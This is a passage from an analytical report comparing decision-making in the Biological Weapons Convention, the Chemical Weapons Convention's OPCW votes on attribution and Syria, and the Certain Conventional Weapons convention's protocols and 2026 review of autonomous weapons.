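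All of this agreement is conditional. Delegates accept each paragraph *ad referendum*, on the assumption that they will later accept the whole document, and no paragraph binds them if they do not. The informally agreed paragraphs are even less secure. On the first day of the August session, delegations reopened some that their own colleagues had accepted in private consultations. The chair, Brazilian ambassador Frederico Meyer, asked what the point was of sending delegates to those consultations and closed the plenary early.

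Some of the resistance was tactical. In the fourth meeting, Russia had stated no objection to some paragraphs but repeatedly declined to confirm them until other delegations confirmed paragraph 16. Meyer told the Russian delegate that no other delegation was doing this. A government that holds back easy paragraphs can trade them for concessions on hard ones, so the percentage of agreed text is a poor measure of how near the members are to a deal.

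The unfinished part also contains most of the questions about power. At the start of the August session, Meyer set aside two of them, the role of consensus in the new bodies and the powers of the annual meeting, because views were so far apart. The next day he set aside a third, economic sanctions and denied exports, which he then sent to a small group led by India and Norway.

The words "by consensus" therefore remained in brackets in several paragraphs that members had otherwise accepted. One of these covers how each review conference would renew the scientific mechanism's mandate. In February delegates had discussed whether the mechanisms should continue until a review ended them or whether each review would have to renew them. The paragraph provisionally agreed in August provides for renewal. If that stands, one state could apparently end the scientific mechanism at any of the five-yearly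 reviews by refusing consent, even if the bracketed words are deleted, because reviews decide by consensus in practice.

Some governments also want the experts' reports adopted by consensus, although many of these governments would accept a text that sets out differing views. A scientific committee that had to agree on every sentence might leave out the warnings that governments need. Meyer himself recognised that scientific findings differ from political decisions.

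The annual meeting's powers affect how soon measures can take effect. Many delegations want it to oversee the mechanisms and take some decisions between review conferences, while others would keep that authority for the review conference alone. Meyer warned in August that unless the group found a way for the 2027 review to put measures into effect immediately, some might have to wait for the next one, in 2032.

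Under one proposal for the scientific mechanism, its chair would compile a list of nominees for the Reporting Committee, and the review conference would approve the list. But the mechanism does not exist until the conference creates it, so there is no chair to compile the first list beforehand. CBW Events suggests a one-off arrangement for the first round. Without something like this, members could create the committee at the 2027 review and have to wait until 2032 to appoint anyone to it.

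NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* similarly reports that the session made real progress on the scientific mechanism but saw deep disagreement over controls on transfers of biological materials and technology. In this decades-old dispute over transfers, exporting states want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme, and importing states want to be able to challenge refusals.

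### An annual meeting that cannot meet properly

A practical objection to giving the Meeting of States Parties more authority is that it has barely functioned since 2022. The last review made it responsible for the budget and for considering the unit's annual report. Each year since, Russia has objected to the terms on which observers may take part, which has prevented members from adopting rules of procedure. Without rules, the meeting can do little beyond setting dates, as the BWC Meeting of States Parties (2024) did for the following year.

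In December 2025 the Australian chair suspended the opening of the meeting for consultations, which were planned for 20 minutes but lasted 90. The meeting then became purely procedural, without a programme of work or rules of procedure. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. Governments submitted their planned speeches in writing, and the meeting's report listed 44 working papers. Guthrie notes that members have not properly discussed the convention's finances or the unit's work since the 2022 review conference.

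This weakens the case for relying on annual meetings. A yearly meeting gives members another chance soon after a failure, as in 2017, but it does not protect them from a state willing to object every year. Such a state can object over something as minor as observers' seating and speaking rights.

The Working Group's last session was scheduled for 7 to 11 December 2026, according to UNODA, and the annual meeting for 14 to 16 December. Neither had begun as of early December, so the outcome of the draft was still undecided. Even if the group adopted its report, members could reopen any part of it at the 2027 review or a special conference.

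### Twenty years of small steps

Supporters of this gradual approach can point to how one step has led to another. Members created the unit in 2006 partly to handle the annual declarations. In August 2026 the unit ran a sponsorship programme that brought 33 experts from developing countries to Geneva. It also now supports the group that may create two further bodies, which Bencini described as a first step towards the institutional framework that the convention lacks. CBW Events reports clear agreement in principle that the 2027 review should set up a further working group on compliance and verification, which members would not have accepted at any time between 2002 and 2021.

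Critics can argue that the proposal shows how little has changed. Technical experts assessed verification measures in 1993, and negotiators had a full draft protocol in 2001, but a quarter of a century later the best available outcome is another group to discuss the subject. Its members would start by debating its scope. In February 2026 the United States wanted to confine it to Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require their destruction, while many other countries wanted it to cover more of the treaty. Governments also still disagree on whether every verification measure must be legally binding.

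Delegations have also retained less experience from these meetings than one might expect, because diplomats change posts every few years. Several organizations worked hard before the 2022 review to teach delegates how scientific advice works, but by February 2026 perhaps only a handful of those delegates were still attending. In August, Bencini likewise saw few people from the conference he had chaired. The unit's staff provide some continuity, but they cannot negotiate on anyone's behalf.

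The critics' case is weaker on causes, because the small steps did not displace a protocol that was about to succeed. The United States had already rejected the protocol, and nothing suggests that members would have agreed on inspections after 2002 if they had refused to hold annual meetings. At most, the meetings gave governments a respectable way to appear active, which may have reduced the pressure to return to the harder question of inspections. American policy has since shifted somewhat. In December 2025 the United States sent an under secretary of state to an event it held in Geneva on a presidential proposal to use AI in verifying compliance with the convention, though many aspects of the idea were unresolved. In August 2026, however, it again raised questions about the words "legally-binding".

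Growth since 2006 has mostly been in services to governments: reminders, training, databases and better-prepared meetings. These are useful, and for a small health ministry they may be the most visible part of the convention. The unit's authority has hardly grown, and after 20 years it still cannot ask a member to explain a suspicious declaration. More training programmes would not give it that right, because members would have to grant it by consensus.

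Bencini also warned that if the group failed in December, the whole process risked "imploding" and members would be back where they were in 2021, because nobody would repeat the past four years. CBW Events agrees that many governments would hesitate to pay for another such process. Some delegates were already wondering privately whether to pursue scientific advice and investigations under the 1925 Geneva Protocol instead. The protocol has no equivalent of Article X, so they would not have to balance a scientific mechanism against one for cooperation.

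## How the chemical weapons regime grew by majority vote outside its reviews

BWC members can give their small secretariat new authority only by consensus. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), which took effect in 1997, works differently because its negotiators created a standing organization along with the ban. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague has its own inspectors, who check that states destroy their declared weapons and who visit chemical plants to confirm that production is peaceful.

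Two bodies of member governments direct the staff. The Executive Council has 41 seats and meets several times a year. The Conference of the States Parties, where each of the 193 members has one vote, meets annually and can hold special sessions. When consensus fails, the Conference can decide matters of substance by two-thirds of the votes cast, and the Council by two-thirds of all 41 seats. Albalawi and Burck (2023) point out in a paper for the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt that the OPCW, unlike the BWC's unit, continues to exist whatever happens at a review.

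CWC members held five reviews between 2003 and 2023. They agreed on a final document at the first three but not at the last two. But they made some of the largest changes in the regime's history at special and annual sessions held shortly before the first failed review and between the two failed reviews.

### The reviews of 2003, 2008 and 2013

When the first review met in spring 2003, the treaty had about 150 members, and some 40 states were still outside it. Many members had not passed the laws required by Article VII to apply the treaty's bans to people and companies at home. Without such laws, a government may be unable to prosecute someone who makes sarin on its territory or to compel a company to report what it produces.

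The review conference identified gaps in membership and national laws and called for an action plan on each, but left the regular bodies to adopt the plans. In October 2003 the Executive Council adopted the plan for universal membership, and the Conference of the States Parties adopted the plan on national laws, which set a target date of November 2005. This division of labour was sensible, since bodies that were meeting anyway produced both plans within about five months of the review.

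Membership passed 180 before the second review in April 2008. The plan's contribution is hard to measure, because many newcomers were small states with no chemical weapons and little reason to stay out. Libya, which did have a stockpile, joined in 2004 after a separate deal with the United States and Britain. Progress on national laws was slower. Twenty years after the plan, CBW Events' *The Fifth CWC Review Conference* (2023), a set of daily reports by Richard Guthrie, still described many members' measures as incomplete.

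The 2008 review mostly continued this work. Switzerland also wanted members to discuss incapacitating chemicals, which act on the nervous system, but the final document did not include the idea. In 2013 members agreed on guidelines for attendance by non-governmental organizations and recommended inviting industry and scientists to reviews. They also expressed deep concern that chemical weapons might have been used in Syria, which was not yet a member, but did not name a culprit.

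In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people. Syria joined the treaty under pressure, and in September, five years before the next review, the Executive Council set the terms for destroying Syria's stockpile.

### The power to identify perpetrators

Chemical attacks in Syria continued after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. The OPCW's fact-finding mission could establish whether someone had used a chemical weapon, but it had no mandate to say who. In 2015 the Security Council created a joint investigation by the OPCW and the United Nations to identify those responsible. It held Syrian government forces responsible for several attacks, including one with sarin at Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and Islamic State for others. The investigation ended later in 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal.

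In May 2018, two months after a Novichok nerve agent poisoned a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury, Britain, the United States and nine other members asked for a special session of the Conference. It met on 26 and 27 June. Even the agenda went to a vote and was approved by 98 to 9, according to the OPCW's *Report of the Fourth Special Session of the Conference* (2018). Kazakhstan, Belarus, Venezuela, Iran and Burundi each proposed an amendment to the British draft, and none received more than 23 votes. The Conference then adopted the draft by 82 votes to 24. The opponents included India, South Africa and the Philippines as well as Russia, China, Iran and Syria. Another 26 members abstained, according to McLeish's *Chemical weapons*, a survey of the year 2018 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute.

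The OPCW's *Addressing the Threat from Chemical Weapons Use* (2018) gave the secretariat two new functions. In Syria, it had to identify the perpetrators wherever the fact-finding mission had found that chemical weapons use was likely and the joint investigation had not issued a report. Elsewhere, a member investigating an attack on its own territory could ask the Director-General for experts to help identify those responsible. The secretariat also had to preserve its information and share it with a UN body that collects evidence on crimes in Syria.

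Opponents argued that the Conference had exceeded its powers. Russia said attribution belonged to the Security Council as part of its authority to take coercive measures. Iran said the treaty did not give the secretariat that function. At the review that November, opponents argued that the change required an amendment conference.

The supporters relied on Article VIII, which lets the Conference decide any matter within the treaty's scope and requires it to promote the treaty's purpose. They also cited the treaty's verification annex, under which inspectors who investigate an alleged attack must report any information that might help identify the origin of the weapon. They had the better argument, since naming a perpetrator imposes no penalty and leaves the Security Council's powers intact. But the objection had some basis, because the annex covers information that inspectors come across during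 an investigation, and a standing team to assign responsibility goes well beyond that.

The opponents next tried to block funding for the new work. In October 2018 the Executive Council voted on the 2019 budget, which included that funding. Twenty-seven members voted in favour, 5 voted against and 8 abstained, which left the budget one vote short of two-thirds of the Council's seats. The Conference took up the budget in November, the first time its members had voted on one, according to a Reuters report in The Moscow Times (2018). McLeish records that the budget passed by 99 to 27, with 18 abstentions, and that a related fund for secure computer systems passed by 94 to 26. Russia and China proposed sending the whole matter to a working group and lost by 82 to 30.

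The secretariat set up the Investigation and Identification Team, which by May 2023 had published three reports on five cases. In each case it found "reasonable grounds" to believe that Syrian government forces had used chemical weapons. In the third report, published in January 2023, the team concluded that the Syrian military had dropped two chlorine cylinders on apartment buildings in the town of Douma in 2018. *CWC Review Conference Fails to Achieve Consensus* (Rozei, 2023) reports that the attack killed 43 people. A fourth report, in February 2024, attributed a 2015 mustard gas attack to Islamic State, which is some evidence against the charge that the team existed only to accuse the Syrian government.

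### The review that followed the vote

The fourth review opened on 21 November 2018, one day after members had suspended their annual session because they could not agree on its report. They could not agree on a report at the review either. According to McLeish, delegations in the main committee fell into three groups: supporters of the June decision, opponents, and a quiet group that either had no strong view or saw no way to reconcile the two sides.

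The conference chair, Agustín Vásquez Gómez of El Salvador, issued a text on his own authority. The OPCW's *Chairperson's Report of the Proceedings of the Fourth Special Session* (2018) lists 18 paragraphs on which members could not reach consensus. Six are in the opening part of the text, and five of those concern the use or possession of chemical weapons in particular countries, including an alleged chlorine attack in Aleppo during the conference. The sixth only notes that members had adopted the June decision by vote.

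Two neighbouring paragraphs are not on the list of disputed ones. In one, members condemned the use of chemical weapons by anyone under any circumstances, and in the other they condemned Islamic State for using them. Members could evidently agree on a general principle and on blaming a group outside the membership, but not on blaming a fellow member.

At the close, on behalf of 57 states, France read a declaration calling for stronger implementation of the treaty. Russia presented another on behalf of 26 states, blaming the disunity on the politicization of chemical weapons use.

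### Novichoks, Syria's vote and police aerosols

Members took three more important decisions before the next review, all at sessions of the Conference.

The first concerned Novichoks, nerve agents that the Soviet Union developed during the Cold War. Using them as weapons was already illegal, because the treaty covers any toxic chemical held for a hostile purpose. But they were not on Schedule 1, the strictest of the treaty's lists of chemicals that states must declare and inspectors monitor. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding them in October 2018, and Russia responded with its own proposals.

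The treaty has a simplified procedure for changing these lists that doesn't require ratification. The Executive Council makes a recommendation, and if no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If a member objects, the Conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if necessary. Russia at first opposed the Western proposal but changed its position after other states accepted an alternative from Moscow, according to Arms Control Today's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*.

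On 27 November 2019 the Conference adopted both proposals by consensus. CBW Events describes a single fall of the gavel followed by spontaneous applause. The possibility of a vote probably helped produce the consensus, because Russia could have delayed the Western proposal but might not have been able to defeat it.

The changes took effect for every member on 7 June 2020, as an OPCW (2019) notice to governments had announced. They were the first additions to the lists since the treaty entered into force, and they brought new duties to declare the chemicals. The practical benefit has come more slowly. *Chemical weapon control and disarmament*, Jakob's survey of 2023, reports that the OPCW's scientific advisers said that year they still had too little information about the newly listed chemicals.

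The second decision arose from the attribution team's first report, in April 2020, which covered three attacks in March 2017 on the Syrian town of Ltamenah. In response, the Executive Council gave Syria 90 days to declare the weapons and facilities involved, in a decision that was adopted by vote, according to HSToday. When Syria did not comply, France and 45 other members asked the Conference to act under Article XII, which allows it to suspend the rights of a state that ignores a request like the Council's.

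OPCW members voted on 21 April 2021 to suspend some of Syria's rights, by 87 to 15 with 34 abstentions, according to OPCW officials quoted in an AFP report on SpaceWar. Syria lost its vote in the Conference and the Council and could no longer stand for the Council or hold office. No member had lost such rights since the organization began in 1997, according to Quinn and Masterson (2021) in *States Censure Syria for Chemical Weapons Violations*. The suspension was to last until members decided that Syria had declared all its chemical weapons and production sites.

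It did not produce a full declaration. Two years later, Syria was still refusing a visa to the lead technical expert of the team checking its declarations. Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, before his government had met the condition.

The third decision settled how to interpret an exception in the treaty. Members may use toxic chemicals for law enforcement, including riot control, and a government could claim that this covers spraying a drug such as fentanyl to knock people out. Russian forces used an aerosol of this kind to end a hostage crisis in a Moscow theatre in 2002, and more than 120 hostages died. The OPCW's scientific advisers found that such chemicals can have a very low safety margin in aerosol form, partly because the dose is uneven and people react differently.

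On 1 December 2021, OPCW members adopted the *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals* (2021). It provides that aerosolised use of these chemicals is "inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" and does not affect other permitted uses. The OPCW (2021) announcement names 52 sponsors but gives no vote count. The U.S. State Department reports that the vote was 85 to 10. Switzerland, which had requested the roll call, said in a statement published by the OPCW (2022) that it regretted the lack of consensus but thought a vote was justified after many years of discussion.

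Russia's envoy complained that the decision contradicted the treaty and did not specify which chemicals it covered. He told TASS that there were about 10,000 such substances, with uses in agriculture and pharmaceuticals. His objection about the missing list is weak, because the decision concerns one method of use for one purpose and does not restrict drug companies or farmers.

The vote left the aerosol decision legally weaker than the BWC's 1991 reading of Article I, which nobody opposed. Ten states voted against the decision, and if they reject its substance, it is not an agreement of all the parties. The decision still guides the OPCW's staff, and a police force that wants to use such an aerosol now has to explain why it is ignoring a decision of the Conference. Members also asked the scientific advisers to report on these chemicals to every future review, and in 2023 the advisers suggested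 that a temporary working group might study them.

### Five days in 2023

The fifth review took place in The Hague from 15 to 19 May 2023. Members had allotted it five working days, compared with eight in 2018 and ten in 2013, and hoped that thorough preparation would make up for the short timetable. A working group under Lauri Kuusing of Estonia had met 22 times in the preceding year. On 2 May he submitted a draft that, according to Jakob, had broad agreement except on some verification issues.

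Relations had deteriorated so far that on the first day the Eastern European members could not agree on their two candidates for vice-chair, and the conference held a secret ballot. Lithuania won 91 votes and North Macedonia 86, while Russia came third with 45. Speeches took up most of Monday and Tuesday. On Wednesday the delegates worked mainly in small groups on single subjects, and the main committee resumed at 11 p.m.

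In *Report by the Chairperson of the Committee of the Whole*, Zabalgoitia Trejo (2023) reported that delegations had agreed on almost all the paragraphs about industrial inspections, staff tenure and geographical diversity, work with outside organizations, and counter-terrorism. Albalawi and Burck report that China and Japan came close to agreeing on a text about the chemical weapons that Japan abandoned in China during the Second World War.

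But on Thursday the last draft still had unresolved paragraphs about Syria. Rozei reports that Russia and Syria objected to any mention of Syrian chemical weapons use. They also rejected references to the attribution team, which they and a few other states considered illegitimate. A larger group from Western Europe, Eastern Europe and Latin America insisted that the document address Syria's violations. On Thursday afternoon the conference chair, Henk Cor van der Kwast of the Netherlands, announced that there would be no agreed document. Guthrie writes that people in the room were surprised by how suddenly the process ended.

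Members adopted the OPCW's *Report of the Fifth Special Session of the Conference* (2023), a factual account of the proceedings. It lists 74 states as supporting a French statement and 11 as supporting a Russian one, with the State of Palestine supporting both.

Van der Kwast blamed a lack of time. The complaint has some merit. After the failure of 2018, members had to review ten years in one week, and officials in capitals had little time to study the draft. But the delegates stopped with most of a day left, and more time would not have changed what Russia and Syria said about who had used chemical weapons. Guthrie thought stopping early was wise, since further argument could have hardened positions.

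Before the conference, some governments had expressed interest in adopting the final document by vote, which the rules allow. No vote took place, and several delegations said afterwards that they were glad nobody had forced one. Judging by the votes of 2021, a text critical of Syria would probably have passed. But its supporters had little to gain from it, because they had already created the attribution team and suspended Syria's rights at other sessions, and they could bring up inspections or staffing at the next annual meeting. A majority text would have repeated their position without offering the shared guidance that makes a review document useful.

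### What voting cost, and what it achieved

Critics of voting argue that it has damaged the OPCW as a common institution. According to the United Nations, Russia told the Security Council that the 2021 suspension broke with a longstanding practice of consensus. Some less partisan states were also uneasy. Malaysia called the attribution decision a "rushed job", and the State of Palestine said it abstained on the aerosol decision because of procedure, not substance, in a statement circulated by the OPCW (2021). Guthrie judged in a later CBW Events report that the June 2018 vote had done political damage.

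Majority voting has had some clear drawbacks. Budgets that used to pass by consensus have repeatedly gone to a vote, and the attribution team became one of the issues states disputed at both failed reviews. Albalawi and Burck, though severe critics of Russia, warn that routinely acting without consensus could be self-defeating, because a norm depends on states sharing it.

The table compares the main decisions. The 2018 figures come from the OPCW's report of the special session and from McLeish, and the 2021 figures come from AFP and the U.S. State Department. The percentages exclude abstentions, as the treaty's voting rule does.

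| Decision | For | Against | Share of votes cast | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018: identify perpetrators | 82 | 24 | 77% | A new investigation team, with three reports by May 2023 |
| November 2018: budget for 2019 | 99 | 27 | 79% | Money for the team |
| November 2019: Novichoks and other agents | Consensus | None | – | Declaration duties from June 2020 |
| April 2021: suspend some of Syria's rights | 87 | 15 | 85% | Syria lost its vote and could not hold office |
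| December 2021: nerve-acting aerosols | 85 | 10 | 89% | An official reading of the police exception |

The decisions passed by large majorities of the governments that voted, but many others abstained or stayed away. Only the budget won the support of more than half of the 193 members. The results are therefore clearer evidence of broad acceptance than of broad enthusiasm.

The number of opponents also fell, from 24 in June 2018 to 10 in December 2021. The votes were on different subjects, so the comparison is rough, but it gives little support to the fear that each vote would widen the split. Nor did the votes prevent cooperation elsewhere. Russia and the Western states made their bargain on Novichoks 17 months after the attribution vote. In 2023 the OPCW opened a new laboratory and training centre, for which 56 members and other donors gave €34.6 million, and inspectors verified the destruction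 of the last declared stockpile, in the United States.

Voting also probably did not cause the underlying division. Russia had ended the joint investigation with its veto before the OPCW vote, and it denied that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons. Four of the six disputed opening paragraphs in 2018 dealt at least partly with chemical weapons in Syria. The review would very likely have failed over these paragraphs even if the special session had never met, and the OPCW would have had no attribution team.

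Supporters can therefore reply that the team has done what members created it to do. It investigated, published its findings and gave the Council and the Conference a basis for action against Syria. Syria had only one of 193 votes in The Hague and later lost it, whereas the accused state at a BWC consultative meeting must agree to any consensus.

The team's findings did not make Syria cooperate, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. But the findings put an official attribution on record and preserved evidence that prosecutors may be able to use. The votes probably did more good than harm, since the alternative was to say nothing about who was responsible.

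The majority used contested votes mostly to direct the OPCW's own staff, spend its budget or apply a penalty already in the treaty. None of these votes gave inspectors a new right to enter an unwilling state. Members adopted the one decision that added declaration duties for all of them, covering Novichoks, by consensus under a procedure written into the treaty decades earlier.

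## Conventional weapons reviews, from blinding lasers to autonomous weapons

Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) decide by consensus, while OPCW members can outvote a minority. CCW members regulate particular weapons through separate protocols, and each government chooses which ones to join. Between 1995 and 2003, this method produced a ban on blinding lasers, stricter rules on mines and a duty to clear leftover explosives after wars. Members have added no new protocol since, and their November 2026 review left open whether rules on autonomous weapons will be binding.

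### A short framework with separate protocols

The 1980 convention is a short text that sets out how states join, which wars the rules cover and how members can add new rules. The bans and restrictions on weapons are in its protocols, and a state must accept at least two of these when it joins. A protocol takes effect six months after 20 states have accepted it.

| Protocol | Agreed | What it does |
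|---|---|---|
| I | 1980 | Bans weapons that injure with fragments X-rays cannot detect |
| II | 1980; stricter version in 1996 | Restricts mines and booby-traps |
| III | 1980 | Restricts incendiary weapons, especially near civilians |
| IV | 1995 | Bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind |
| V | 2003 | Requires states to deal with unexploded and abandoned munitions after a war |

The main advantage is that members can add new rules without renegotiating existing ones. A government that dislikes a new protocol can stay out of it and keep its existing obligations, and the others can go ahead without it. The United States joined the laser protocol in 2009, more than ten years after it took effect for its first members. An AI body could use the same design to add rules for willing states without changing its founding text.

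The drawback is uneven coverage. The convention has 128 members, but only 111 states had accepted the laser protocol by May 2026, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese newspaper's summary of the latest review.

Joining a protocol is voluntary, but the convention's members adopt its text by consensus, so a government can veto rules that it would have been free to ignore. It may well want to, because once most states have accepted a ban, a country that still uses the weapon has to justify itself to its allies and its own public, and its arms companies lose customers. Voluntary membership makes a new protocol less threatening to a reluctant power, but often not enough for that power to let it through.

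### Lasers and mines at the first review

France asked for the first review in 1993, ten years after the convention took effect, mainly because mines were killing and maiming civilians in countries such as Cambodia and Angola. The conference opened in Vienna in September 1995, and its first success was on blinding lasers rather than mines.

Sweden and Switzerland had raised the subject of blinding lasers in the 1980s. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization in Geneva that promotes the laws of war, then brought together eye doctors, lawyers and military specialists to study it. A laser built to blind can destroy a soldier's retina from a long distance, and doctors cannot restore the sight. By 1995 a Chinese company was offering such a weapon for sale and the American military was developing its own. The Pentagon had resisted a ban but changed its policy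 shortly before the conference. Members adopted the protocol on 13 October.

The ban covers only lasers "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, and it does not prohibit making or owning them. Armies can still use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs, dazzle people temporarily or disable optical equipment, even if this accidentally blinds someone. Members agreed more easily because the ban was narrow and no major army yet relied on the weapon. Supporters of new rules often cite the protocol as a case of banning a weapon before anyone used it widely. That is a reasonable description, though nobody can know how many armies would have bought blinding lasers without the ban.

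Mines were harder to restrict because many armies had large stocks of them and regarded them as useful. Members failed to agree in Vienna and needed two more sessions in Geneva before they adopted the stricter mines protocol in May 1996. It applies to civil wars as well as wars between states. It bans anti-personnel mines that ordinary metal detectors cannot find, and it requires mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy or deactivate themselves. Long-lasting mines remain legal inside marked and guarded areas. States could delay some of the requirements for up to nine years.

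About 40 governments already wanted a complete ban on anti-personnel mines, and the rules fell well short of that. The rules were also complicated, and an army under attack could easily break them, for example by abandoning a minefield it was supposed to guard.

The same conference asked for more frequent reviews, "with consideration to be given to holding a review conference every five years". The United Nations' *Final Document of the Fifth Review Conference* (2016) traces the five-year cycle to this recommendation.

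### A protocol on what wars leave behind

The second review, in December 2001, dealt with two remaining gaps. Apart from the 1996 mines protocol, the CCW's rules mostly covered wars between states, but many wars of the 1990s took place within one country. Members therefore extended the convention to civil wars.

The other gap was munitions that remain dangerous after the fighting ends, such as unexploded shells and ammunition that retreating troops left behind. At the review conference, members set up a group of governmental experts to study these explosive remnants of war. At their annual meeting a year later, members told the group to negotiate "an instrument", and at the annual meeting in November 2003 they adopted the result as Protocol V. They did not have to wait for the next review conference in 2006.

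Under Protocol V, the party in control of an area must clear or mark explosive remnants there once the fighting ends. A party that used munitions there must record what it fired and where, as far as practicable, and share the information with whoever controls the area. Many duties have qualifications such as "where feasible", and the main clearance duty doesn't cover munitions left by earlier wars. These limits made the protocol acceptable to major military powers, and Russia, China and the United States joined it.

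Critics of the convention tend to overlook this. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report relaying the *Guardian*'s account of the 2026 review, says members have made no new weapons law in 30 years. The actual gap is 23 years, which is still long.

### Mines and cluster munitions leave the convention

In October 1996, five months after members adopted the mines protocol, Canada held a conference in Ottawa for governments that wanted a total ban. Its foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the delegates by inviting them back to sign a treaty by the end of 1997. Austria wrote the first draft, and the final negotiation, in Oslo, allowed decisions by a two-thirds majority. The United States took part but wanted an exception for Korea, among other changes. The other governments refused, and the United States did not sign. In December 1997, 122 states signed the treaty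 in Ottawa.

The Ottawa treaty is much simpler than the CCW's mines protocol. Members may not use, make, keep or transfer anti-personnel mines. They must destroy their stocks within four years and clear their minefields within ten, although they can request more time for clearance. They have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines. A complete ban is also easier to monitor, since an observer who finds a newly laid mine doesn't have to check whether it was detectable or properly fenced.

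Cluster munitions followed a similar path. These weapons open in the air and scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, and those that fail to explode can kill civilians years later. Israel used them heavily in southern Lebanon in the summer of 2006. At the CCW's third review that November, several states proposed negotiating binding rules, but members could agree only on further expert discussions. Norway announced that it would start its own process, and a conference in Dublin adopted the resulting treaty on 30 May 2008. Governments signed it in Oslo that December, so it is known as the Oslo treaty.

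The drawback in both cases was that the largest military powers stayed out. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither treaty. Russia and Ukraine have both fired cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States has supplied them to Ukraine. The Oslo treaty also makes a concession to NATO members by letting them take part in operations alongside allies that use cluster munitions.

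The bans negotiated outside the CCW have lost members whose security situation changed. Lithuania withdrew from the Oslo treaty in 2025. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, have left the Ottawa treaty. They are still bound by the CCW's weaker protocol on mines, as are Russia, China, India, Pakistan and the United States. The protocol therefore covers both states that would not join the Ottawa treaty and states that joined and then left.

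The exits also made it harder to reach agreement inside the CCW. At the fourth review in 2011, the United States supported a protocol that would have banned cluster munitions made before 1980 and restricted newer ones. It argued that this would cover large stockpiles outside the Oslo treaty. About 50 states, most of them supporters of that treaty, objected that the draft would give legal approval to weapons they had just banned. Their objection was understandable, because states could have used a weaker, newer text to excuse the weapons. But it left the conference without a protocol, so the states outside the Oslo treaty accepted no new limits.

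The willing states gave up little by negotiating outside the CCW. In 1996 it had just finished its mines rules, and in 2006 its members would not agree to negotiate on cluster munitions. Each time, the willing states got stronger rules for themselves within two years, but they had to rely on disapproval to influence everyone else.

### Ten years of talks on autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon can select and attack a target without anyone approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who switches the weapon on may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. A remotely piloted drone is not autonomous if a person chooses each target. Some autonomous weapons do not use AI.

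CCW members began informal talks on autonomous weapons in 2014. At the fifth review conference, in December 2016, they created a group of governmental experts open to every member. By 2019 the group had agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the laws of war apply to these weapons and that humans remain responsible for using them.

Many governments wanted the next review to start treaty negotiations. The conference ran from 13 to 17 December 2021, according to the United Nations' *Final document of the 6th Review Conference* (2022). The United States, Russia and India opposed negotiating binding rules, and members gave the experts only ten more days of meetings in 2022 to consider proposals and possible measures.

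At their annual meeting in November 2023, members gave the group a clearer task: to "consider and formulate, by consensus, a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging the instrument's nature (United Nations, 2025). Elements here are building blocks for a later text, such as definitions or proposed rules.

The experts adopted their report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. The report defines autonomous weapons as systems that can identify, select and attack targets without a person intervening, unless the people planning the attack choose the specific target and the timing. The experts say commanders should limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation, and should be able to switch a weapon off where feasible. They also say that armies should guard against biased data and operators who trust the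 machine too readily, and that responsibility cannot pass to a machine.

These points are sensible, but most of them restate or apply existing law. According to 日本時事新聞, the ICRC objected that the experts had not agreed on any new prohibitions. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects nobody can predict. The second ban had broad support but does not appear in the final report.

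The convention's ordinary meetings were also in trouble by then. The annual meeting of November 2025 lasted 31 minutes, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*. Delegates skipped the general debate and set the dates for the 2026 expert sessions and the review conference.

### What governments wanted from the 2026 review

On 29 October 2026, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee to call on CCW members to negotiate an instrument. The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained.

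The numbers are large, but "an instrument" need not be a treaty. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026), a Greek report on the talks. Antena 3 reports that Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea were among those that preferred a non-binding agreement, although it also reports that European and NATO states were open to a protocol. Some governments may have supported opening talks without wanting the result to bind them.

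Members were considering three main proposals when the review opened on 16 November. The table compares them with the eventual decision, using details from 日本時事新聞 and Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*.

| Proposal or decision | Product | Deadline | Meeting days |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by the end of 2029; report to the 2031 review | 10 a year |
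| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 in 2027 |
| Elmer Schialer of Peru, chair of the committee responsible for the mandate | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 a year |
| Adopted on 21 November | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 a year |

The United States gave its reasons in a working paper dated 4 November. It argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also argued that autonomous functions could reduce the danger to civilians if armies used them properly, and that nobody had shown that the weapons required new legal limits.

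The point about speed is partly valid, since the blinding-laser protocol took almost three years to come into effect and AI systems can change a great deal in that time. But members could agree on a few lasting bans in a protocol and put technical guidance in a separate document that they update every year. The seven states behind the one-year proposal wanted to settle the remaining disagreements during the negotiation, without another round of preliminary discussion.

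In papers for the expert group over several years, Russia has argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons and does not need updating. It has also said that automation can make attacks more accurate and so reduce mistaken strikes on civilians. Russia accepts the CCW as the right place to discuss these weapons but considers a binding agreement premature.

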